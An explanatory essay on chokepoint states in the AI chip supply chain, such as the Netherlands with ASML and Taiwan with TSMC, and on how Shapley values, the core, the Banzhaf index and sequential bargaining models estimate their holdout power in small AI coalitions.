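# Holdout and veto power of chokepoint states in small AI coalitions

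## The suppliers an AI coalition cannot replace, and what holding out means

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips that nobody can yet make without companies based in a few countries. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Taiwan has TSMC, the contract manufacturer that makes most of the world's leading-edge processors. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that one or very few suppliers control and that buyers cannot easily replace. Chokepoint states are the countries that host such suppliers.

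Governments have begun to form small AI coalitions, groups that agree to keep chips from a rival, secure supplies for one another, or build AI together. The convener, so far the United States, organises the group and seeks the other states' consent. It cannot achieve much without some of the chokepoint states. A state it needs can hold out by delaying or refusing consent until the terms improve. How much that state can gain by holding out, and whether its bargaining position strengthens or weakens as the coalition grows, depends first of all on how hard its suppliers are to replace.

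### One AI chip, step by step

If a coalition wants to control who gets advanced AI chips, the simplest way to find out whom it needs is to trace one accelerator, the kind of chip used in AI data centres, from design to installation in a server.

An AI chip's design is most likely American. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain and put the share of AI accelerators held by Nvidia, a Californian firm, at about 86 per cent. Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, and three firms hold 74 per cent of the market for it. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, name Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens as the suppliers and call the business overwhelmingly American.

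Chipmakers also depend on a few suppliers for materials. Five firms sell 90 per cent of the silicon wafers on which chips are built, and Japan supplies the speciality chemicals, including the light-sensitive coatings on which circuit patterns are printed. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers use in small amounts. It has already used that position by putting gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banning exports to the United States in 2024.

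A lithography machine then prints the pattern onto the wafer with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML makes every EUV machine in the world. It has rivals in older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 names two Japanese companies, Canon and Nikon, as the main ones. ASML sold 327 lithography systems of all kinds in 2025, a very small number for an industry of this size. ASML itself depends on chokepoint suppliers in Germany. Carl Zeiss SMT is its only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and TRUMPF provides the light sources for EUV.

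The machine goes to a fabrication plant, or fab. Taiwan does 92 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic fabrication, by Akimitsu's figures, and TSMC does nearly all of that. TSMC also took 72.5 per cent of revenue from contract chipmaking of all grades in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9 per cent and SMIC of China third with 5.4 per cent.

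An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Only three companies make it in quantity. *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) gives SK hynix 50 per cent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and the American firm Micron 18 (the figures are rounded). Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. That change hardly matters to a coalition's convener, because both companies are South Korean. Their joint share was 83 per cent in the second quarter, up from 79 per cent in each of the previous four quarters.

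The last step is packaging, which joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a slice of silicon that carries the connections between them. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this step at 90 per cent. That may be too high, since DIGITIMES forecast in 2025 that 28 per cent of the relevant capacity in 2026 would be "CoWoS-like", meaning closely equivalent. Substitutes are on their way. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes two rival methods from the Taiwanese firms ASE and SPIL and one from Intel, EMIB-T, which Intel is preparing for high-volume production to serve customers in 2027. TrendForce News' *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) reports that, with TSMC's packaging lines full, some orders have already gone to Intel's plant in Malaysia.

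### A large share, an indispensable supplier and a right of veto

These percentages don't directly measure bargaining power, because a very large customer may be able to find an alternative to the dominant seller. Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators, yet Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because it designs its own chips. ASML is in a stronger position than Nvidia because nobody has found an alternative to its EUV machines.

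Market shares also depend on how the market is defined. TSMC's 72.5 per cent share falls to 44 per cent in *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), a forecast for 2026 that uses a wider definition and counts companies that manufacture their own designs. Whether a coalition could manage without Taiwan depends instead on who else could make the chips, and that has changed a little. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. A coalition without Taiwan could therefore still obtain some leading-edge chips, but nowhere near the present quantity, because TSMC's most advanced lines are full and its competitors are small. Over the next few years, Taiwan is close to indispensable for making these chips in volume, but less so for making them at all.

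A member is indispensable when the coalition cannot reach its goal without it. *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes the same idea as control over inputs that others "cannot route around". The sums involved can be small. According to Pham and Scholten, a country with a billion dollars of irreplaceable lithography optics to sell is in a stronger position than one with ten billion dollars of ordinary steel.

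Akimitsu gives the economic reason. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a small rise of x per cent in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times x per cent. Where the input is one per cent of the cost, a ten per cent price rise adds only 0.1 per cent, too little to worry any buyer. Losing the input altogether stops production. A state that hosts such a supplier therefore has much more to gain from threatening to withhold the input than from threatening to raise its price. It can demand up to the value of everything the coalition could no longer do without the input, which may be many times the value of the input itself.

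The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which Akimitsu uses to measure concentration, is more useful here when calculated by country than by company, because a convener bargains with governments. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and TSMC's 90 per cent of packaging contributes 8,100. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Counterpoint's latest memory shares give a score of about 3,900 by company and about 7,200 by country, with the two Korean firms added together.

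A formal right of veto, by contrast, is a coalition rule that lets one member block a decision. A coalition that decides by consensus gives this right to every member, including one with no chip industry. A state can also be indispensable without having a vote. The Netherlands has no say in how Washington writes its export rules, but as Bruegel observes, American controls on lithography tools work only with Dutch cooperation.

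### The company owns the machine, the government signs the licence

ASML and the Dutch government have different powers, though the discussion so far has used "ASML" and "the Netherlands" interchangeably. ASML owns the technology, but Dutch law requires an export licence for an EUV machine, so the government decides whether one may leave the country. Export control remains a national power within the European Union, so the government does not need approval from Brussels or the other member states.

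The interests of ASML and the Dutch government can diverge. Customers in China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, down from 36.1 per cent the year before. If the government gives up those sales in exchange for, say, an American security promise, ASML bears much of the cost of a deal that benefits the government. ASML tells investors that it does "not control the licensing process or approval criteria".

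Licensing also mostly gives a government the power to block exports of machines. It doesn't let the government get more machines built or move a customer up TSMC's queue. The companies make those decisions, and as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out, they can ration scarce capacity, set the terms of their licences and decline to serve particular countries. A convener can therefore deal with governments alone if it only wants chips withheld from a rival, but it will need the companies too if it wants a steady supply for itself.

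A company can also answer to more than one government. ASML needs American licences as well as Dutch ones for some of its sales, and it has factories in Connecticut and California. ASML also says that if the German company Carl Zeiss SMT stopped its deliveries, it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. In principle, that makes Germany as indispensable to EUV as the Netherlands, but Germany would find it harder to block supplies. Most goods of this kind move between EU members without an export licence, so Berlin would have to find some other legal means of stopping them.

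### The last house on the street

Holding out is easier to explain with a small land deal than with the chip industry. Suppose a developer wants to replace a row of four houses with a block of flats. Each house is worth €300,000 to its owner, and the cleared site would be worth €2 million to the developer. The houses are worth €1.2 million in total, so the project would create €800,000 of new value, called the surplus. If talks fail, each owner still has a house worth €300,000, which is the owner's disagreement payoff. A concession is anything the developer adds to win a signature, such as money or a flat in the new building.

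Now suppose three owners have sold for €300,000 each. The developer holds three houses worth €900,000 as houses, but all four together would make a site worth €2 million. The last owner can ask for anything up to €1.1 million, and at that price she takes the whole surplus. She can ask for more than the others did only because she hasn't signed yet, since her house is no better than theirs. The other owners can work this out too, so each would prefer to sign last. If they all wait long enough, the flats never get built, although everybody could have gained from them.

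Her position is weaker if the developer can build around her. If a smaller block on three plots would be worth €1.5 million, her plot adds only €500,000, and she cannot get more than that however long she waits. Her position is also weaker if refusing would leave her worse off. If the developer can credibly threaten to leave three derelict houses next door, which would cut the value of hers to €200,000, she may accept a price she would otherwise have refused.

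Both changes have counterparts among chokepoint states. Intel's packaging method is a way of building around Taiwan. The Dutch disagreement payoff is the value of ASML's continued sales to China minus the harm from any penalty Washington would impose, and a convener with large markets and military guarantees can impose heavy penalties. The concessions are more varied than in a house sale and can include money, market access, an exemption from a tariff or a rule, a promise of protection, and votes in the coalition.

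The comparison fails in two ways. A homeowner sells once, but a state decides on export licences repeatedly, so it can agree today and hold out over the next shipment. A chokepoint, unlike a plot of land, can also disappear. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will have no working EUV machine of its own before 2030, and they argue that every use of the supply chain as a weapon gives Beijing another reason to stop depending on it. The argument should also apply to a convener, because a chokepoint state that demands too much gives its own partners a reason to pay for a substitute. The United States has already set aside more than $50 billion to bring chipmaking home, some of it for plants that TSMC is building there.

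### Indispensable for what?

Which states can hold out depends on what the coalition is trying to do. The coalitions discussed here are small enough for the convener to bargain with each government individually, and there are roughly three kinds.

An export-control alliance needs every state that could sell its target an adequate replacement for the controlled product, because a single seller outside the alliance can defeat the controls. Only one country supplies EUV machines, but Japan is a second supplier of DUV machines through Canon and Nikon. The alliance therefore has one indispensable equipment supplier if its controls cover only EUV machines, and two if they also cover DUV machines.

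A supply-chain pact, such as the American-led Pax Silica, is meant to keep its members supplied, so it needs enough capacity but not every supplier. If South Korea stayed out, Micron could meet part of the members' need for memory, though its 18 per cent of the market would leave them badly short. In an export-control alliance, Micron's cooperation would not stop the two Korean firms from selling to the other side. A supply-chain pact is also vulnerable to chokepoints it cannot recruit, most obviously Chinese gallium.

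A joint AI project, in which several states pool chips and researchers to build advanced systems, also needs supply, but only enough for its own use. Machines and chips that members already own count towards that amount, so a supplier has less leverage if it refuses to join at a late stage. It still keeps some, because lithography machines need servicing, and ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced ones remotely if a hostile power seizes them.

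China's role depends more on the coalition's goal than any other state's does. In an export-control alliance, China is the target. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes a treaty under which states would jointly halt the most dangerous AI development and verify the halt by monitoring memory production, chip fabrication, packaging and EUV machines. The monitoring looks manageable because fewer than 20 fabs matter for AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But China has its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips, so the halt would fail without it. China could therefore hold out for better terms, just as the Netherlands can now over export controls.

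## What power indices give an indispensable member

Whichever of the four owners in the street signs last could ask for the whole €800,000 surplus, but they can't all have it. Chokepoint states have the same problem. If a coalition fails without the Netherlands and also fails without Taiwan, each government can claim the whole surplus because none of it exists without that government's consent, and the two claims add up to twice the surplus. Game theorists have devised several rules for assigning each member a share in such cases, and they call some of these rules power indices.

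### Three states and six joining orders

All of these rules start from a cooperative game, which *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes as a set of players and a number v(S) for every group S of players. This number is the most that the group can secure by acting together. The description leaves out who makes the offers, in what order and with what information. In the simplest kind of game, the members of a group can split v(S) in any way they like, as they could with money.

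A joint project to make advanced AI chips from American designs, with Dutch lithography machines, in Taiwanese fabs would need all three states. (South Korea, Japan and Germany would matter too, but this example omits them to keep the arithmetic short.) If the project's surplus is 1, the coalition value v is 1 for the three states together and 0 for any one or two of them.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing such a surplus in 1953. Members join one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever its arrival adds. That credit depends on the order of joining, so a member's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. Three states can join in six orders. In all six, the first two arrivals add nothing and the last adds 1. Each state comes last in two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

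The general formula for member i is

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! ÷ n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where n is the number of members, |S| is the size of coalition S, and the sum runs over every coalition that includes i. The second bracket is what i adds to the coalition. The first is the share of joining orders in which i arrives just after the other members of S and before everybody else. For Taiwan, the only coalition that counts is the one with all three states, and its weight is 2! × 0! ÷ 3!, or 2/6.

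Shapley derived the formula from four axioms and proved that no other rule meets them all. The shares must add up to the whole surplus. Two members who contribute the same to every coalition must get the same share. A member who contributes nothing to any coalition gets nothing. If the members play two games, their shares in the combined game must equal the sum of their shares in each. Serrano regards this last axiom as a mathematical convenience with little moral content. H. P. Young showed in 1985 that one can replace it with the requirement that a member's share depend only on what that member adds to each coalition.

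In the three-state example, the first two axioms are enough to determine the answer, because any of the three states can block the project, which makes them interchangeable. Someone who thinks the United States should count for more than Taiwan, because it has the larger economy or provides the military protection, is objecting to that symmetry. The formula reflects such advantages only if they change what some coalition can achieve.

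The Shapley–Shubik index is the same rule applied to voting. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) used it to measure power in legislatures, where every coalition either wins or loses. In each joining order, exactly one member, called the pivotal member, turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A member's index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. The chip project also either succeeds or fails, so the index again gives each state 1/3.

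A member's size does not directly affect its power index. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a government needs 50 votes. Any two parties can form a government, so the party with 2 seats has the same index as the others.

### A substitute for Taiwan

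Now add a fourth player that can do everything Taiwan does. The project needs the United States, the Netherlands and either of the two chipmakers. There are 24 joining orders. Taiwan is pivotal only if the United States and the Netherlands have both joined already and the substitute has not, which leaves two orders:

- United States, Netherlands, Taiwan, substitute
- Netherlands, United States, Taiwan, substitute

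Taiwan's share therefore falls from 1/3 to 2/24, or 1/12, and the substitute also gets 1/12. The United States is pivotal in the six orders in which it joins last and in the four in which it joins third after the Netherlands and one of the chipmakers. Its share is 10/24, or 5/12, and the Netherlands gets the same.

No real substitute can fully replace Taiwan. Intel and Samsung can make some leading-edge chips, but far fewer than TSMC. Suppose the project achieves its full value whenever Taiwan is a member, but only a fraction s of that value when it has to rely on the substitute. Taiwan then adds value even when it joins last.

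| When Taiwan joins | Number of orders | Added value, perfect substitute | Added value, partial substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the United States and the Netherlands, before the substitute | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Last of all | 6 | 0 | 1 − s |
| At any other point | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over the 24 orders gives Taiwan 1/12 + (1 − s)/4 of the surplus, which is about 23 per cent for an illustrative s of 0.4. Each ten-point improvement in the substitute lowers Taiwan's share by 2.5 points.

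The other three players divide Taiwan's loss equally. The substitute gets s/12, while the United States and the Netherlands each rise to 1/3 + s/12, or about 37 per cent when s is 0.4. So the Netherlands gains as much from a rival to TSMC as the United States does, even if Washington pays for the rival's factories. (The calculation ignores what the factories cost.)

Taiwan's share also depends on who controls the substitute. Samsung is South Korean, and Seoul could ask for something in return for its cooperation, whereas Intel is American. If the United States already controls the substitute, the game has three players again, and the United States and the Netherlands can achieve s without Taiwan. Taiwan adds 1 − s when it joins last and nothing otherwise, so its share is (1 − s)/3. With s at 0.4, this is 20 per cent instead of 23, and a perfect American substitute would reduce it to zero.

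All of this applies to coalitions that want to obtain chips. If there were a second chipmaker, an export-control alliance would need both, so Taiwan would still not be replaceable.

### Divisions that no group would walk away from

Francis Edgeworth first described the core in 1881, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959. A division of the surplus is in the core if every group of members receives at least as much in total as it could secure on its own, so no group would gain by leaving.

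With three indispensable states, the condition rules out almost nothing. No single state or pair can achieve anything alone, so no group has a reason to leave, whatever it gets. Because the core includes both an equal split and a division that gives everything to Taiwan, it does not help predict how indispensable members will divide the surplus.

A perfect substitute would leave Taiwan with nothing. If Taiwan received 5 per cent of the surplus, the United States, the Netherlands and the substitute could produce the full surplus without it and share the extra 5 per cent. The same applies to any positive share, and to the substitute, so both chipmakers get nothing and the United States and the Netherlands can divide the surplus in any proportion. If the coalition could produce only 40 per cent of the surplus with the substitute in Taiwan's place, Taiwan can get anything from nothing to 60 per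 cent, the part that would be lost without it.

| Substitute for Taiwan | United States | Netherlands | Taiwan | Substitute | Taiwan's range in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | – | 0–100% |
| Foreign, s = 0.4 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 0–60% |
| American, s = 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 20% | – | 0–60% |
| Foreign, perfect | 41.7% | 41.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| American, perfect | 50% | 50% | 0% | – | 0% |

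*The columns for the four players show Shapley values. An American substitute has no share of its own, because its contribution counts as American.*

One rule gives a supplier with a perfect foreign rival 8.3 per cent, and the other gives it nothing. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, discusses the same difference in a market for gloves. One trader has a left glove, two others have a right glove each, and a pair is worth a dollar, while a single glove is worth nothing. The Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove about 67 cents and the other two about 17 cents each. Price competition would leave those two with nothing, since either would undercut the other to avoid being left with an unsold glove. Shapley defends the 17 cents as credit for bargaining power that competitive prices don't reflect, because traders on the crowded side of a market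 can sometimes collude to hold the price up.

Which figure is better for Taiwan depends on whether the convener could play two chipmakers off against each other, which would require both to have spare capacity. TSMC's most advanced lines are full, so zero is probably too low for as long as they stay full.

The core can also be empty. Serrano gives an example with three players, any two of whom can produce the whole surplus. However the surplus is divided, some pair can do better by dropping the third. The three companies that make high-bandwidth memory would be in this position if a chip coalition needed any two of them and nothing else was scarce.

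### Influence over a decision, or a share of a prize

The Banzhaf index ignores the order in which members join. A member's Banzhaf measure is the probability that its decision settles the outcome when every other member tosses a coin to decide whether to support the coalition. In *Neural Payoff Machines*, Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues (2022) write this measure for member i as the average of v(C with i) − v(C) over every coalition C that i could join. Dividing each member's measure by the total gives the index. In the three-state example, a state is decisive only when both of the others say yes, which happens with probability 1/4, so each state again has an index of 1/3. With a perfect foreign substitute, Taiwan is decisive in one of the eight combinations of the others' choices and the United States in three. Taiwan's index is therefore 12.5 per cent, compared with a Shapley value of 8.3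 per cent.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, argue that the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices measure different things and that political scientists have confused them for decades. The Banzhaf index measures influence, meaning a member's chance of changing a decision that affects everybody. It doesn't require members to make deals, and it makes sense even when the ballot is secret. The Shapley–Shubik index measures the share a member can expect of a prize that only the winners divide, which presupposes bargaining and binding agreements.

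A chokepoint state deciding whether to join an AI coalition could gain in two ways. Keeping chips from a rival benefits every member, whatever terms it joined on. Concessions are more like a prize, since a state gets them only for signing. Because a holdout bargains over concessions, the Shapley value is the more suitable measure of what it might obtain. The Banzhaf measure suits votes taken once the coalition exists. Felsenthal and Machover, however, have more confidence in the Banzhaf measure. They see no fully satisfactory index for dividing a prize, because nobody has conclusively solved the problem of how more than two parties bargain.

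### What a forecast would have to assume

Reading the table as a forecast that Taiwan will get a third of whatever an AI coalition gains, or 20 per cent once Intel improves, requires several assumptions that chip diplomacy satisfies poorly.

Shapley's ordinary formula assumes that members can transfer gains freely and measure them on a common scale. Governments can pay each other, but much of what they trade in an AI coalition isn't money. An American promise to defend Taiwan is of no use to the Netherlands, and Taiwan could not trade part of it for lithography machines. The costs don't transfer easily either, since ASML loses the sales when the Dutch government refuses a licence. Serrano lists three main versions of the Shapley value for gains that members cannot transfer, but no agreed way of choosing between them.

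The usual justification also treats every joining order as equally likely. In practice the United States organises the coalition, so it is always there first. Only two orders begin with the United States. The Netherlands is pivotal in one and Taiwan in the other, so each gets half and the United States gets nothing. An organiser is unlikely to get nothing, which suggests that the joining story is a poor description of how coalitions form. Shapley and Shubik never meant it as one. Felsenthal and Machover quote their warning that the orders are "just a convenient conceptual device". In their view, only the axioms can justify the index. But relying on the axioms makes the index weaker as a forecast, because governments need not bargain according to them.

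The example assigns a payoff of zero to a state that stays out, as if it carried on as before. If the convener can punish refusal, this disagreement payoff falls below zero and the shares change. Shapley adds that a threat must do very little harm to the side making it. If the Netherlands withheld EUV machines from Taiwan, ASML would lose some of its best customers, so the threat is less convincing than the simple model implies. John Harsanyi modified v to allow for threats that harm the side making them, but using his version for chips would mean estimating how much each threat would hurt each side.

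The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis raised a different objection in 1999, during a dispute over the European Union. They argued that power indices leave out what governments want and the procedures they use to decide. The objection also applies to chip coalitions, because a Dutch government that already wants to keep EUV machines out of China has little reason to hold out for a large concession, even though its index is the same as that of a government that would prefer to sell.

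Felsenthal and Machover accept that the indices leave out preferences, but consider this an advantage for some purposes. Governments and their policies change, while the structure of a voting rule stays in place. An index measures the power that comes from the structure alone, and can serve as a benchmark for the power a particular government actually has. The same defence works for supply chains, except that their structure itself changes as new factories open. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, similarly describes the value as an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects.

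### How well the indices have done

Two models of bargaining lead to the 1/3 without assuming Shapley's axioms. In one, devised by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, a randomly chosen member proposes a division. If anyone refuses, the talks usually start again, but there is some risk that the proposer drops out with nothing and takes its contribution with it. Serrano reports that the expected result is the Shapley value if the members' strategies don't depend on the history of the talks. The rule about who drops out fits chip coalitions poorly, because the United States doesn't normally leave its own coalition when another government turns down its offer.

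Uchiyama (2026), in *Links Are Not Enough*, models bargaining in which no country drops out. A randomly chosen country proposes a coalition and a division, every country in that coalition must accept, and refusal only causes delay. If k countries are indispensable, each one's share approaches 1/k as the countries become more patient, and every other country's share approaches zero. That gives 1/3 each when the project needs all three states. If Taiwan had a perfect substitute, the United States and the Netherlands would take half each. This agrees with the core but not with the Shapley value, which gives Taiwan 1/12. A replaceable supplier's share therefore depends much more on the choice of model than the equal split between indispensable members does.

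Bachrach and colleagues let software agents learn their own bargaining strategies by trial and error. The agents took turns proposing a team and a division of one unit of reward, and a new round began if any proposed member declined. Their final rewards corresponded closely to the Shapley value. The result shows that self-interested bargaining can produce such shares. It is weak evidence about governments, because the game was designed to meet the main assumptions that agents can divide the reward freely and refuse without punishment.

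The pipelines that carried Russian gas to Europe provide evidence from real governments, since they depended on transit countries much as chipmaking depends on chokepoints. In *Investment Options and Bargaining Power*, Hubert and Ikonnikova (2009) calculated each country's power from the layout of the network. The main transit countries, Belarus and Ukraine, appeared strong when the model included only existing pipelines. Russia was clearly dominant once the model also included pipelines that the parties could build, mainly because it could reach its customers directly through the Baltic Sea. When they compared the model with actual transit and import agreements, the Shapley value explained the power of the major transit countries better than the core or the nucleolus, a rule that selects the single division under which the most dissatisfied group has the least to complain about.

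This is the best evidence that the Shapley value can describe real bargaining between states, though it covers one commodity in one region. Gas transit also suits the model better than chips do, since the parties can settle a dispute over fees in money. The result on investment options probably carries over to Taiwan, whose position depends on the fabs its partners could build as well as those already running. But a second way round a chokepoint may be worth much less than the first. Hubert and Cobanli (2023) found that the Nord Stream pipeline under the Baltic had huge strategic value, while South Stream, another project to bypass the transit countries, added little leverage. The same pattern appears in the chip example, where a first perfect foreign substitute takes Taiwan from 33.3 per cent to 8.3 and a second takes it only to 3.3.

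Nobody appears to have published a Shapley or Banzhaf index for the AI chip supply chain. The nearest thing is Uchiyama's calculation of how much each of 80 economies contributes to a joint effort to reconcile their trade agreements, many of which are inconsistent with one another. Ukraine has the largest Shapley share, at 9.2 per cent, followed by Costa Rica with 6.8 and the United States with 5.2. Germany's share rounds to zero, although it has 56 treaty partners to Ukraine's 36. Ukraine's partners belong to separate blocs, and no agreement that includes Ukraine joins those blocs together, so the other economies cannot reconcile the agreements without Ukraine but can easily do so without Germany. The shares are estimates from 120 random orders in which the economies might join the effort, with a margin of error of one or two percentage points.

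Uchiyama also found that the number of indispensable economies depends on how ambitious the repair is. No economy is indispensable for a modest repair, but ten are for a more thorough one and 22 are for a still more demanding target. A chip index would also depend on the coalition's goal. A coalition that only wants a few thousand advanced processors for a research project might count Intel or Samsung as a nearly perfect substitute for TSMC, while one that wants to supply all its members' data centres would have to set s much lower. Calculating the index will therefore require a separate estimate of s for each goal, based on production figures and information from engineers.

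## Bargaining when members join one after another

Three indispensable states can each expect a third of the surplus if they can refuse without penalty and the order of signing makes no difference. Neither condition is likely to hold when a convener recruits suppliers of AI chips, because the convener can threaten a reluctant government with tariffs and can settle with one government before turning to the next.

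### What refusing would cost

In 1950 John Nash proposed that two bargainers choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs, which are what each would get without a deal. If they can transfer gains to each other freely, each receives its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever agreement adds. As Rasmusen notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), the axioms behind Nash's rule extend to any number of players, but no step-by-step model of bargaining among more than two has become standard.

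In the example of the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan, a surplus of 100 exists only if all three join. If failure leaves each of them with nothing, each gets 33.3. If the United States can make refusal cost the Netherlands 30, for example with tariffs, failure would leave the Netherlands at −30, so agreement would improve the three states' combined position by 130. Each state's share of that gain is 43.3. The United States and Taiwan therefore end up with 43.3 each, and the Netherlands, starting from −30, ends up with 13.3.

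If the Netherlands signs, the United States does not have to impose the penalty, but the threat still leaves the Netherlands with 20 less. Taiwan gets half of that 20, although it made no threat.

Penalties usually also hurt the country that imposes them. American tariffs raise prices for American buyers, and cutting ASML off from American parts would delay machines that American chipmakers have ordered. This harm lowers the convener's own disagreement payoff.

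| Penalty for Dutch refusal | United States | Netherlands | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Costs the Netherlands 30 and the United States nothing | 43.3 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| Costs the Netherlands 30 and the United States 10 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.7 |
| Costs the Netherlands 30 and the United States 15 | 33.3 | 18.3 | 48.3 |

With three parties, the United States gains from the threat only if the penalty would hurt the Netherlands more than twice as much as it would hurt the United States. In the last row, the Netherlands still loses 15 because of the threat, but all of that goes to Taiwan.

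The timing of the harm also matters. Nash's formula includes what a party receives while the talks continue. The amount it could get by leaving for good only sets a minimum for its share, because a threat to leave is believable only if leaving pays better than staying. Suppose the Netherlands could earn 20 outside the coalition by selling more machines to China. If it can make those sales during the talks, it gets 20 plus a third of the remaining 80, or 46.7. If it has to break off the talks first, the 20 makes no difference, because it can already expect 33.3 by staying. If it could earn 40 by leaving, the other two members would have to give it 40.

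The same reasoning applies to punishment. A tariff already in force hurts the Netherlands for as long as the talks last. A tariff that would take effect only after a final refusal puts less pressure on the Dutch government, which can avoid it by continuing to talk, unless there is a real risk the talks will collapse or Washington will end them.

### Signing first or signing last

Nash's rule puts everybody at one table. Suppose instead that the United States settles with the Netherlands first and with Taiwan afterwards. In each set of talks, a coin toss decides which side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so on average the two sides split whatever is at stake between them. (Muenster and Reisinger (2026) also measure bargaining power by a party's chance of making such an offer.)

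If the United States hands over each concession at signing and cannot take it back, the result is easiest to find by working backward. By the time the Americans meet the Taiwanese, the concession to the Dutch is gone whether or not Taiwan signs. The whole 100 depends on Taiwan's signature, so each side gets 50. The Dutch and the Americans can foresee this in their earlier talks, so they divide only the 50 that will remain after Taiwan's share, and each gets 25.

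The order of advantage reverses under a contingent agreement, in which the Dutch have to make their concession only if Taiwan also signs. The United States and the Netherlands first decide how much of the eventual 100 to reserve for the Dutch. Whichever side makes the offer will try to keep everything, so the Dutch get 50 on average. The Americans and the Taiwanese then divide what is left.

| When the United States pays | Netherlands (signs first) | Taiwan (signs last) | United States |
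|---|---|---|---|
| At each signing, irrevocably | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Only once both have signed | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The developer's street of four houses was an example of the first row, so every owner wanted to sell last. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-Assembly Problem*, by Swope, Schmitt and colleagues (2010), gives the same theoretical prediction for one buyer and two sellers: contingent contracts favour the first seller, and non-contingent contracts favour the second. The sellers in their laboratory did not behave that way.

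The exact shares depend on how far ahead the parties look. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, also find that the last seller gets half and the one before it a quarter when sales are final. But when the buyer can cancel earlier purchases, or buys only options, all three parties get a third. The equal split depends on their assumption that the buyer and the first seller treat the second seller's price as fixed. A convener that looks further ahead will notice that promising the Netherlands an extra 10 leaves 10 less to share with Taiwan, so Taiwan gets 5 less. The convener will therefore resist Dutch demands less, and the Dutch share rises from a third to a half.

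In the coin-toss version, the United States keeps 25 under either kind of agreement, whether or not it goes to Taiwan first. The suppliers therefore have much more reason than the United States to argue about the order and the terms of payment, at least as long as both eventually sign.

### Deals that never start

A supplier that joins may lose its sales to China, and the convener gains little from the first supplier's sacrifice until the other one joins too. The analysis so far has assumed instead that nobody loses anything while the coalition is incomplete.

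Suppose a coalition is worth 100 and joining costs each supplier 35 in lost sales. The three states would be 30 better off together. But if the Netherlands has already joined and been compensated, Taiwan can ask for its own 35 plus half of the remaining 65, or 67.5. That leaves 32.5 for the Netherlands and the United States, less than the Dutch losses alone. The convener can foresee this, so it never opens the talks. Miceli and Segerson derive the general condition for two sellers. Where one supplier's consent is worthless without the other's, the coalition goes ahead only if its value is at least three times what joining costs each supplier, although it would be worthwhile at anything above twice that cost.

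A contingent agreement removes this obstacle because neither supplier gives anything up, and the convener pays nothing, until both suppliers have signed. Under Miceli and Segerson's equal split, each supplier would receive 45 and the United States would keep 10.

Chip diplomacy falls between the two kinds of agreement. A tariff cut resembles a purchase with a right of cancellation, because the convener can reverse it if the next government refuses to join. The convener cannot recover weapons it has delivered or money a chipmaker has spent. On the supplier's side, the Dutch government can resume granting export licences, but a Chinese customer that has switched to a local toolmaker may not come back.

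When payments are final, the convener also has a reason to choose carefully which supplier to approach first. Suppose joining costs one supplier 10 and the other 30. The convener ends up with 12.5 if it starts with the cheaper supplier and 7.5 if it starts with the more expensive one. The cost of the first signature is sunk by the second round, so the convener does better by keeping that cost small. In *Bargaining order and delays in multilateral bargaining with heterogeneous sellers*, Sarkar (2016) works out when a buyer who bargains by offer and counteroffer prefers to begin with the seller that values its unit less.

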